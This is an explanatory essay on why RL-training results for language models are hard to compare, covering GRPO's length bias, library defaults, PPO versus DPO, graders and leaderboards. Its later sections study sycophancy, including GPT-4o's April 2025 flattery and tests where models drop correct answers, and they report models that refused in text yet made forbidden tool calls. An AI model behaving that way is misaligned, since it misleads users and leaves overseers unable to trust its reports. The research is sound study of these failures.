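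In a controlled comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B, responses kept getting longer under GRPO after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO kept the length under control, and its wrong answers on five mathematics benchmarks were much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. Dr. GRPO removes two divisions from GRPO's formula, one by response length and one by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from the length term alone. Still, the result suggests that the loss formula could have caused some of the steady growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses during training, which many people took as a sign of emerging reasoning.

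The bias doesn't invalidate every result obtained with GRPO. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only right answers with training on only wrong ones, a test that the length term could easily distort. Its team repeated the test with the corrected loss and saw the same trends.

### Defaults in training libraries

Liu, Chen and colleagues also checked five open code bases for PPO, including TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, and found that all five divided the loss by response length. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every text fills a context of fixed length. It would also have been harmless in OpenAI's 2019 stylistic continuation tasks, where every continuation had 24 tokens.

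Published formulas don't establish which version of PPO is standard. The objective in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* doesn't divide by response length, while the one in Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, does. A team that writes "we used PPO" could mean either. The published InstructGPT objective is written for whole responses, so it doesn't show how the code averaged over tokens.

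An appendix to *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) lists three defaults that differ silently between TRL, verl and OpenRLHF: whether the loss averages over tokens or responses, whether training skips groups in which every response earned the same reward, and whether PPO's upper and lower clipping limits can differ. Even within TRL, the GRPO trainer offers four loss types and a choice between probability ratios per token or per response. *Rollout Cards* concludes that two papers reporting "GRPO" results can't be compared unless they name the variant.

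The reported size of the effect is less reliable. The change in loss averaging is credited with leads of 7.3 and 15.7 points over two other 7B models on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Those leads are between whole systems, and at least one of the other models, SimpleRL-Zero, was trained with PPO. AIME has only 30 problems, so 7.3 points is about two problems. The controlled comparison found similar accuracy with and without the correction.

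A library's defaults also change over time. According to Pan, TRL switched to averaging over tokens in August 2025, so the same GRPO script could train with a different loss after an upgrade. The GRPO label can also mislead. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) describes its runs as GRPO, but its settings table lists the DAPO loss and a KL coefficient of zero. Readers can see this only because the paper includes the full configuration.

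Some differences arise only when something fails. When the program that grades a response crashes, the library Verifiers records a reward of zero and includes it in the group's average. If all four responses in a group are right but the grader crashes on one, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.75, so training would discourage a correct answer. Without the crash, all four advantages would be zero and the group would have no effect.

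Many libraries generate responses with one program and train on them with another, which can cause further problems. Masters and colleagues describe a case in verl where the training program inserted empty reasoning blocks that had not been present during generation. This shifted the boundaries of the assistant's turns by tens of tokens in long conversations, and six users reproduced the problem. In another case, OpenRLHF users got different reward curves from two releases of the same generation program, even with the same random seed.

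Hardware adds smaller differences. *Is it RL or Data?* re-evaluated a model on one machine and got identical responses to all 1,396 problems. On another machine, 6 to 10 per cent of the problems changed outcome, even though the model always chose its most probable token. Accuracy moved by up to 2.3 points on the main test and 5.0 points on problems unlike the training data. These changes are much smaller than the differences the paper found between GRPO and rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers, but about as large as several of the effects it found from data selection.

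Large effects can persist when the library changes. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) compared GRPO with on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model guides a student on the student's own responses. GRPO gave better results for the same compute in two versions of verl and in another library, Tinker. The Tinker comparison also used a different model family and size. Agreement across different software is much better evidence for a ranking than several runs in one library.

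### Conclusions that depend on the base model

*Tricks or Traps?* set out to explain why papers on reinforcement learning gave contradictory advice. For example, GRPO's developers recommended normalising rewards within each group, while the developers of REINFORCE++, a rival method, recommended normalising them across the whole batch. Liu, Liu and colleagues reimplemented the competing techniques in one library and tested each separately on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using both pretrained versions and "aligned" versions that had already been through post-training. They trained the models on easy, medium or hard sets of about 5,000 maths problems and evaluated them on six mathematics benchmarks.

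Several recommendations held only under some conditions. Averaging the loss over tokens helped the pretrained models but did little for the aligned ones. Raising PPO's upper clipping limit encouraged useful exploration in the aligned models. Skipping the division by the rewards' standard deviation worked better when rewards were nearly all the same, as on easy problems, because dividing by a tiny number can inflate the update.

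Further training raised the aligned models' accuracy by only about 2 per cent, so a technique may seem useless on them only because there was little left to improve. The study explains how two honest teams could reach opposite conclusions. But all its models came from one family, so its preferred recipe, which beat GRPO and DAPO in these tests, also needs checking on other models.

Earlier papers had reported that models improved at mathematics even when trained with random rewards, on a single problem, or with penalties for wrong answers and no reward for right ones. Most of that work used Qwen models. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and added logic puzzles. Some of their accuracy figures for different rewards follow, in per cent.

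| Model and test | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Incorrect rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 (mathematics) | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen, SynLogic (puzzles) | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, KOR-Bench Operation (invented operations) | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
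| Llama, KOR-Bench Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |

Training with random rewards improved Qwen's accuracy in mathematics more than half as much as training with correct rewards, but it made Llama worse. A team that tested its reward code only on Qwen and mathematics could see accuracy rise by 16 points even if the reward was broken.

Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how well the model can already do the task. They measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the estimate for one problem is

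pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct answers out of eight, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. A model with a high pass@k already has the ability, the argument goes, and almost any training brings it out.

An alternative explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60 per cent of a MATH500 problem, Qwen completed the rest word for word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for Llama. But neither model could do this for the Operation problems, and both improved on those problems when trained with random rewards, so memorisation can't fully explain the result.

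The pass@k explanation doesn't fit the results on KOR-Bench's Counterfactual problems. Wu's team counted these as a task that both models could already do, yet incorrect rewards lowered both scores. The comparison between the two families is also uneven, because the Qwen model had only been pretrained, while the Llama model had also been instruction-tuned. The safer conclusion is that correct rewards helped both models on every test, while the effect of the shortcuts depended on the model and the task.

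The size of a gain from reinforcement learning depends on how developers format the prompt. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested two Qwen models, before any reinforcement learning, on five mathematics benchmarks with different prompt formats.

| Format | Average, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Average, Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Qwen's own template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
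| The question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

With suitable training problems, reinforcement learning brought the smaller model to about 40 per cent with any of the three prompt formats that lacked worked examples. A paper that started from DeepSeek's template could therefore report a gain of 32 points, and one that started from the bare question a gain of 7, even though their final models would be nearly the same. OpenAI's comparison of InstructGPT with GPT-3 had a milder form of this problem, since InstructGPT's lead shrank when GPT-3's prompt included examples.

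These results are a reason to be cautious about RLHF findings that outsiders have replicated. Many of the replications used Pythia, LLaMA or another small open model, and results from the same model family may agree because of what those models had already learned in pretraining.

### PPO against direct preference optimisation

Comparisons of update rules have found anything from almost no difference to a large one. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) trained a 3B Qwen model on an arithmetic puzzle with PPO and then with GRPO, and the final rewards were 0.567 and 0.575. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) reports that a 3B model trained with GRPO beat a 7B model trained with REINFORCE++ on a set of tasks that require many actions, such as crafting items in a text game. The paper calls this a "fundamental algorithmic advantage", but one training set-up is limited evidence for such a broad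 claim. It also describes GRPO's baseline as learned, although it is the group's average reward.

The best-known dispute is over whether PPO or DPO works better for training on preference data. OpenAI and Anthropic had used PPO in their published recipes, but by early 2024 many of the strongest open chat models used DPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), by Shusheng Xu and colleagues, argued that PPO had looked weak in academic tests because people had tuned it badly. Xu's team found that it helped to normalise the advantages, use large batches, and slowly update the reference model towards the policy. With these changes, PPO beat DPO on tasks from dialogue to competitive programming.

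Xu's team also constructed a case that DPO gets wrong. Suppose there are three possible responses, the data show only that the first is preferred to the second, and the reference model never gives the third. DPO's loss depends only on the first two, so a policy that gives the three responses with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 reaches the lowest possible loss, even though it usually gives a response that nobody has judged. PPO can't settle on this policy, because giving the third response any probability would make the KL penalty infinite.

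This example makes PPO look safer than it is. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the penalty is finite. If β were 0.05 and the reference model gave the first response a probability of one half and the third a probability of one in a million, a reward model that overrated the third by one point would make the third the optimal policy's most likely response. PPO avoids DPO's failure only if the reward model scores unfamiliar responses reasonably well.

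*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, by Hamish Ivison and colleagues, varied the preference data, the update rule, the reward model and the prompts separately. With the same preference data, PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 points in general domains. Better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points. So if a comparison of methods doesn't control for the dataset, the choice of dataset could easily reverse the ranking.

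Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the update rule, because PPO trains on responses that the current policy generates, whereas ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set written in advance. With PPO, developers can also improve the reward model and a separate set of prompts. Comparisons therefore tend to favour DPO at default settings and PPO after heavy tuning. Default settings can be a fair test for a team with a week to work, and heavy tuning can be a fair test for a laboratory with a large staff.

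A ranking of methods at one model size does not carry over to another. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained models under identical conditions and found that the methods ranked differently at 3 billion parameters than at 7 billion. At 1.5 billion, a variant of GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points, although earlier theoretical work had argued that the two methods were equivalent. Open experiments at these sizes are therefore weak evidence about which update rule would suit a flagship model.

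### How much of the gain is length

Longer responses can account for much of the apparent success of any of these methods. Suppose a reward model gives short responses an average of 1 point and long ones 2, whether the supervised model or the trained policy wrote them. If the supervised model writes long responses 30 per cent of the time and the policy 80 per cent, the average score rises from 1.3 to 1.8, even though the policy writes no better than before at either length.

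In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Prasann Singhal and colleagues tested how much of RLHF's improvement comes from longer responses. They trained policies with PPO on three preference datasets and compared the scores of responses of similar length before and after training. Most of the improvement in reward came from longer responses. Training with a reward for length alone also reproduced most of RLHF's measured improvement over the supervised models. They attributed this mainly to the reward models, which had learned from their training data to give longer responses higher scores.

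These findings are consistent with RLHF teaching more than length. Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more of what the reader needs, but a judge who favours length will exaggerate the success of a reward for length. In the Reddit summarisation experiments, length explained only part of the improvement, so how much it explains evidently depends on the task and the judge.

An improvement in win rate is therefore hard to interpret without the lengths of both sets of responses. Choices that affect length include the maximum number of tokens, any penalty for unfinished text, and how the loss is averaged over tokens. A report can describe its reward and update rule correctly and still omit all of these choices.

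### What a report's silence means

Readers can't easily fill in an unstated training choice by assuming that the laboratory did whatever was standard at the time, because it is hard to tell what was standard. Between January 2025 and June 2026, 1,598 papers proposed a general method of reinforcement learning for language models. Pan's study of seven training libraries found that only 37 of these methods, or 2.3 per cent, reached the main code of even one library. A library may also include a method as an option that nobody selects.

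Maintainers declined or redirected proposals for only 12 of the 1,561 methods left out, and about 95 per cent never came up in the libraries' public discussions, so exclusion doesn't show that a method is poor. Those discussions also contain little information about what goes wrong in practice. Of 7,075 threads, Pan found 48 that reported a training failure, and in 23 of those the user named no cause.

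The technical reports of large open-weight models are a second source of evidence, and Pan read 13 of them. Thirteen recent methods, including DAPO's separate clipping limits and Dr. GRPO, are available in at least three of the libraries. Eight of these methods are listed as used in at least one report, and none of them appear in four of the reports. Two of those four, on DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-Nemotron, came out before most of the methods existed. The third is on Kimi K2, whose developers had kept an earlier objective of their own. The fourth, on OpenAI's gpt-oss, gives no detail about the training algorithm, so OpenAI may have used all of the methods or none.

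If a report doesn't mention a training method, how much a reader should infer from that depends on how detailed the rest of the report is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all developers use a certain method, and that a detailed report would mention it 60 per cent of the time when the developer used it. If a detailed report doesn't mention the method, the chance that the developer used it falls from 50 to 29 per cent. If a terse report would mention it only 5 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to 49 per cent.

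Three of the 13 reports use their own names for variants of the common methods, so a reader searching for the usual terms would miss them. Library defaults are an unreliable guide to unstated settings, because only 4 of the 13 reports name one of the seven libraries as their training system, and most of the others used in-house code.

The reports on GPT-4, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 are among the less detailed in this comparison. If they don't mention a KL coefficient, a length penalty or an averaging rule, that isn't evidence that the laboratory left it out of training, used the common value or thought it unimportant. An outside team that uses a library's default instead is making its own choice and should report it as such.

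## Comparing GPT, Claude and Gemini when their recipes are unknown

People who cannot see how a laboratory trained its model can still test the finished product, and it is tempting to work backwards from the product to the training. Suppose a tester finds that Claude abandons a correct answer less often than GPT when the user objects. The argument might then run as follows:

1. Claude and GPT behave differently on this test.
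2. Anthropic trains Claude with Constitutional AI, and OpenAI describes other methods.
3. Therefore Constitutional AI makes a model harder to sway.

The first premise may be true, but only for particular model versions, dates and prompts. It also depends on how the tester accessed the models. A chat app usually adds a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message), so a developer who calls the same model directly may get different behaviour.

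The second premise exaggerates the difference between the companies. Judging by their own reports, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all combined human preferences with judgements by models, in proportions that outsiders don't know.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because the two products also differ in their base models, fine-tuning data, rewards, update rules and system prompts, and sometimes in how the tester ran the evaluation. If each of these six factors had only two settings, there would be 64 combinations. The tester has seen two of them, and those two may differ in all six factors.

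An outsider can use the same evaluation for both products and remove part of the system prompt by calling the models directly. The companies control the other four ingredients. For the inference to hold, someone has to compare models that share most of those four.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares sycophancy across 13 open checkpoints from five families, each with a base model and at least one model trained from it. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 8B both started from the same Llama base, so the base model cannot explain a difference between them. OLMo 2 7B has separate checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the final stage, so a tester can examine one stage at a time. Each stage still combines an algorithm with a dataset, and separating their effects requires further training runs.

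OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not released a comparable series of checkpoints for their flagship models. The nearest substitute is two successive versions of one product, which probably share more ingredients than products from different companies do.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

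An outsider who had saved answers to the same prompts before and after the update could have shown that ChatGPT had become more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. But they could not have identified the cause, because new weights, a new system prompt or a change in how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations could each have produced the same answers. OpenAI's Sunday night repair showed that the system prompt alone can change the answers considerably, so tests on Saturday and on Monday morning could have given different results without any retraining in between.

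Comparing GPT-4o with Claude that weekend would have been even more misleading. A tester might have concluded that human feedback produces flattery and that a written constitution prevents it. By Wednesday the difference in flattery would probably have been smaller, although neither company had replaced its training method. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to train the earlier, more balanced GPT-4o.

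In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison called that post "relatively thin" and welcomed the fuller account that followed on 2 May. In it, OpenAI disclosed that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

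Each change had looked beneficial in its own test. Suppose, for example, that the existing reward scores a candid answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance towards flattery by 0.08. The candid answer still wins with any one or two of the changes, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.04. A company that tested the changes one at a time would not see the reversal.

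OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It did not publish a training run with the thumbs-up reward removed, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from that reward. The explanation is plausible, and it is embarrassing enough to OpenAI that it is unlikely to be mere publicity, but it still counts as "laboratory report only".

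OpenAI's tests before the launch also show that product comparisons based only on which version people prefer may favour the sycophantic one. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' reactions.

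### Does RLHF increase sycophancy?

The GPT-4o episode fits a common claim that RLHF makes models sycophantic. People often trace the claim to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave models a short user biography that included an opinion, then asked a two-choice question on the same subject. A model that ignored the biography would match the user's opinion about half the time.

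Anthropic's larger models matched the user's views much more often than its smaller ones. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and the tendency was present before any RLHF. Summarising these results in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) write in one passage that RLHF increased sycophancy, and in another that it did not reduce sycophancy and sometimes increased it. The second summary is closer to the data.

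In 2023 an outside researcher tested OpenAI's models on Anthropic's questions about language research and found a different pattern. The 175-billion-parameter base model, davinci, gave an average probability of 53.7 per cent to the answer that matched the user's view, barely above chance. Larger base models were no more sycophantic than smaller ones, but two fine-tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic.

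Readers suggested several reasons for the disagreement, and the discussion disposed of most of them:

| Possible reason | What a check showed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's prompt ended with "I believe the best answer is" | Adding this moved davinci from 53.7 to 56.7 per cent, and the newer base model davinci-002 from 53.5 to 52.6 |
| Anthropic counted how often the matching answer was the likelier one, instead of averaging its probability | The results were very similar with either measure |
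| Anthropic's "zero-step" models had already learned to imitate a helpful assistant | Perez replied that they had not |

The most likely remaining explanation is that the base models differ, perhaps in their pretraining text, which neither company has released. Google's results were closer to Anthropic's. Wei and colleagues found that sycophancy rose by 19.8 per cent between the 8B and 62B versions of PaLM, Google's model at the time, and by another 10.0 per cent at 540B. The claim that larger base models are more sycophantic therefore counts as "finding replicated" on PaLM, but it did not replicate on OpenAI's models.

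OpenAI's fine-tuned models are not evidence that PPO is the cause of sycophancy either. If text-davinci-003 was the only one of the series trained with PPO, as AlpacaFarm reported, then text-davinci-002 became sycophantic without it. Its predecessor text-davinci-001 was much less sycophantic, even though it was trained with a supervised method of the same name.

Wei and colleagues got a similar result under better control, because they could compare each PaLM model with a version fine-tuned from it. Supervised instruction tuning, without any RLHF, made the 8B model follow the user's opinion 26.0 per cent more often. The tuned models even endorsed the claim that 1 + 1 = 956446 if the user said he agreed with it. Google then reduced this sycophancy with more supervised training, fine-tuning the models for another 1,000 steps on examples in which the truth of a statement was unrelated to the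 user's opinion. Agreement with the user on matters of opinion fell by 4.7 to 10.0 per cent, and all but the smallest model stopped endorsing false sums.

### Looking inside the reward

Anthropic could examine its own reward and training run. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) began by testing five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found that all five were sycophantic to some degree. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when the user asked whether it was sure, and Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent when the user suggested a wrong answer. The companies had trained all five assistants with human feedback, so this part of the study had no comparison group and could not show that the feedback caused the sycophancy.

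The team therefore looked at 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 described each pair of responses by 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, and a statistical model used those features to predict the workers' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but its effect was modest. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Workers also favoured truthful responses.

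Optimising against the preference model used for Claude 2 had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2's feedback came to depend more on whether the user liked a text, and the model more often repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem. But best-of-n sampling with the same preference model on an earlier Claude made the poem mistakes less frequent. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning had contributed. Only Anthropic has the checkpoints and the preference model, so the results for Claude 2's training are "laboratory report only".

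Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why the same method can work in both directions. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the starting model's chance of agreeing. For the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength β, the chance of agreeing changes by

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the responses that agree with the user, m₀ is the same average over those that correct the user, and Z is the average over all responses. Suppose p is 0.3, β is 0.1 and agreeing responses all score 0.1 points more than correcting ones. Training then raises the chance of agreeing from 30 to 54 per cent. If the correcting responses score 0.1 points more instead, the chance falls to 14 per cent. Because of the factor p(1 − p), a model that almost never agrees with a false belief will change little unless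 the reward gap is large.

To see which direction is common, the team collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many prompts and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Best-of-n made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest, as the formula predicts. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the supervised model it started from.

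Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels are more biased towards agreement when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people who hold a mistaken belief may reward a model for sharing it. The people who wrote the prompts provided ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings and the comparisons in Anthropic's early dialogue data, whereas InstructGPT's labellers mostly judged answers to customers' prompts. Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture directly, but if it is right, two companies could use the same algorithm and get different amounts of sycophancy because they recruited judges differently.

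### Evidence from newer open models

Open models with published checkpoints allow better tests of which training stage causes a behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured OLMo 3 7B after each stage. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled with DPO and stayed high through the final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

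The same study then varied the preference data. Training OLMo only on pairs judged by a GPT model increased sycophancy less than half as much as training on the full dataset. Training only on the other subset, which pairs answers from a stronger and a weaker model, increased it more than the full dataset did. Every run used DPO, so the choice of data accounts for much of the effect.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through the released training data of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. OLMo 3 trains on about 17 times as many supervised examples as preference pairs, so the supervised data could contribute substantially to sycophancy. The DPO result shows that a much smaller set of preference pairs can still have a large effect.

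*No Matter Who You Are* (Sun, Jun and colleagues, 2026) compared two base models with their post-trained versions, and the results depended on which kind of sycophancy it measured. The last two rows of the table come from questions that people had answered with personal advice or judgements.

| Measure | Gemma 2 9B, base | Gemma 2 9B, post-trained | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained |
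|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when challenged | 58% | 75% | 48% | 72% |
| Validates the user's feelings, open questions | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Accepts the user's framing, moral dilemmas | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Post-training made both models much more validating, but it made Gemma less likely to accept a user's account of a moral dilemma uncritically. A tester who had used only the moral dilemma measure would have concluded that Google's training reduced sycophancy. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it cannot distinguish the effects of RLHF from those of the supervised stage.

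In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) tested models on questions they could answer correctly while several other models argued for a wrong answer. In 10 of 12 comparisons across four model families, the base model accepted the wrong answer at least as often as the tuned one.

There is good evidence that training on preferences increases sycophancy when the reward or the preference data favours agreement, but the general claim that RLHF increases sycophancy is too broad. The narrower claim counts as "finding replicated", though mostly on open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. This evidence does not show how sycophantic the current GPT, Claude and Gemini models are, or which part of their training causes it.

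### Graders and harnesses

A comparison of products also depends on the evaluator's choices. Masters and colleagues regraded saved outputs from several benchmarks under different published rules. They did not rerun any model, so the change in score came entirely from the grading rule.

| Benchmark | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | A pass meant beating the median entrant, or winning a gold medal | 34.2% or 13.3% |
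| τ-bench (tasks that require using tools) | The grader checked the final database, or the tool calls | Up to 16.9 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | A missing answer counted as a failure, or did not count | A gap of 15.6 or 13.3 points between two systems |
| GPQA (science questions) | The way of extracting the answer | 1.0 point |

Changing the grader on τ-bench reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a buyer would have chosen OpenAI's model from one set of scores and Anthropic's from the other. Neither grader is simply wrong, because checking the database measures whether the model completed the task, while checking the tool calls measures whether it did so in the expected way. Both models are now old, but the problem also affects other models.

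In the SWE-bench example, GPT-4o was run in two different programs. One failed to submit a repair for 50 of the 500 problems, and the other for 4. Leaving those cases out hides part of the first program's weakness. None of the 50 code repositories that Masters and colleagues audited reported the number of failed runs next to the headline score.

Safety comparisons have the same difficulty. Masters and colleagues reanalysed 4,855 responses in which models had refused or avoided a harmful request in writing. In 1,002 of them (20.6 per cent), the model had made a forbidden tool call anyway. A tester who read only the text would have counted all 4,855 as safe.

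These effects were small on benchmarks with a single short answer and larger on tasks with many steps. As companies sell their models more for long tasks, graders will have to make more of these choices.

The harness, the program that puts questions to a model and collects its answers, can change a score substantially, even on a short-answer test. Masters and colleagues cite a case in which Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with one harness and 48.8 per cent with another. The two harnesses worded the prompts and extracted the answers differently. The model's weights were identical in both tests, so training cannot explain the 14.9-point gap. Changing the prompt template moved the MMLU scores of Mistral and Mixtral models by up to 24.6 points.

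### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Companies can also choose which of their models to put forward. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, ranks models by visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that the site had let a few large companies test many private variants and publish only the ones they chose, and that Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

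The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the top-rated variant would score about 20 points too high on average. A company that tested only one variant would not have this advantage.

The leaderboard's operators replied that variants are not equally good, so a company that picks the best one may be offering a better model. They also regarded testing before release as a useful service open to other developers. The reply is fair but incomplete. The winner's lead will be partly genuine and partly luck. New votes on the released model would gradually remove the luck, but the company would still have the advantage of 27 attempts to find out what the site's visitors like.

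Even a genuine lead in the rankings is hard to use as evidence about the effects of training, because it may show that one company tried more variants rather than that its usual recipe is better. Llama 4's first high ranking came from a version tuned for conversation, whose weights differed from those Meta released, so anyone who studied the released model to explain the ranking was studying the wrong model.

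### What product comparisons can support

One view is that users and regulators do not need the training recipe. A hospital choosing an assistant wants to know how often it will endorse a patient's false belief, and the harm is the same whatever training caused it. A regulator can set a limit on that rate and test each product against it without knowing how the model was trained. Testing the product also covers the system prompt and tools that customers will use, which a test of the bare model would miss.

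Product tests can support claims about a named version under stated conditions, but those claims go out of date quickly. The sycophantic GPT-4o was fully deployed for only about three days before the rollback began. A regulator relying on product tests would have to repeat them after every update, including changes to the system prompt. It would also need a test for the particular fault. In April 2025 OpenAI had many tests, but none for sycophancy.

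The opposing view is that product comparisons cannot guide research when the recipes are unknown. A researcher deciding whether to replace human labels with AI feedback needs to know what that change would do if everything else stayed the same, and can learn almost nothing about this from the fact that Claude and GPT differ. The objection also applies to a regulator who wants to restrict training methods as well as results, for example by banning rewards based on thumbs-up ratings.

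| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This version of ChatGPT flatters users more than last week's | The same prompts put to both versions |
| Claude resists false corrections better than Gemini | Repeated tests of dated versions, with the same prompts and grader |
| The thumbs-up reward caused GPT-4o's flattery | Training runs with and without that reward |
| RLHF makes models more sycophantic in general | Controlled runs with several base models, datasets and rewards |

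Product comparisons can also refute claims that are too general, because a single well-tested counterexample is enough, even if the product's recipe is secret. In preliminary experiments, Wei and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Google's Bard showed no significant sycophancy on their tests. They suggested that extra fine-tuning data or a system prompt might be the reason, but could not tell which. Because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, the result counts against the claim that RLHF always makes a chatbot sycophantic on such questions.
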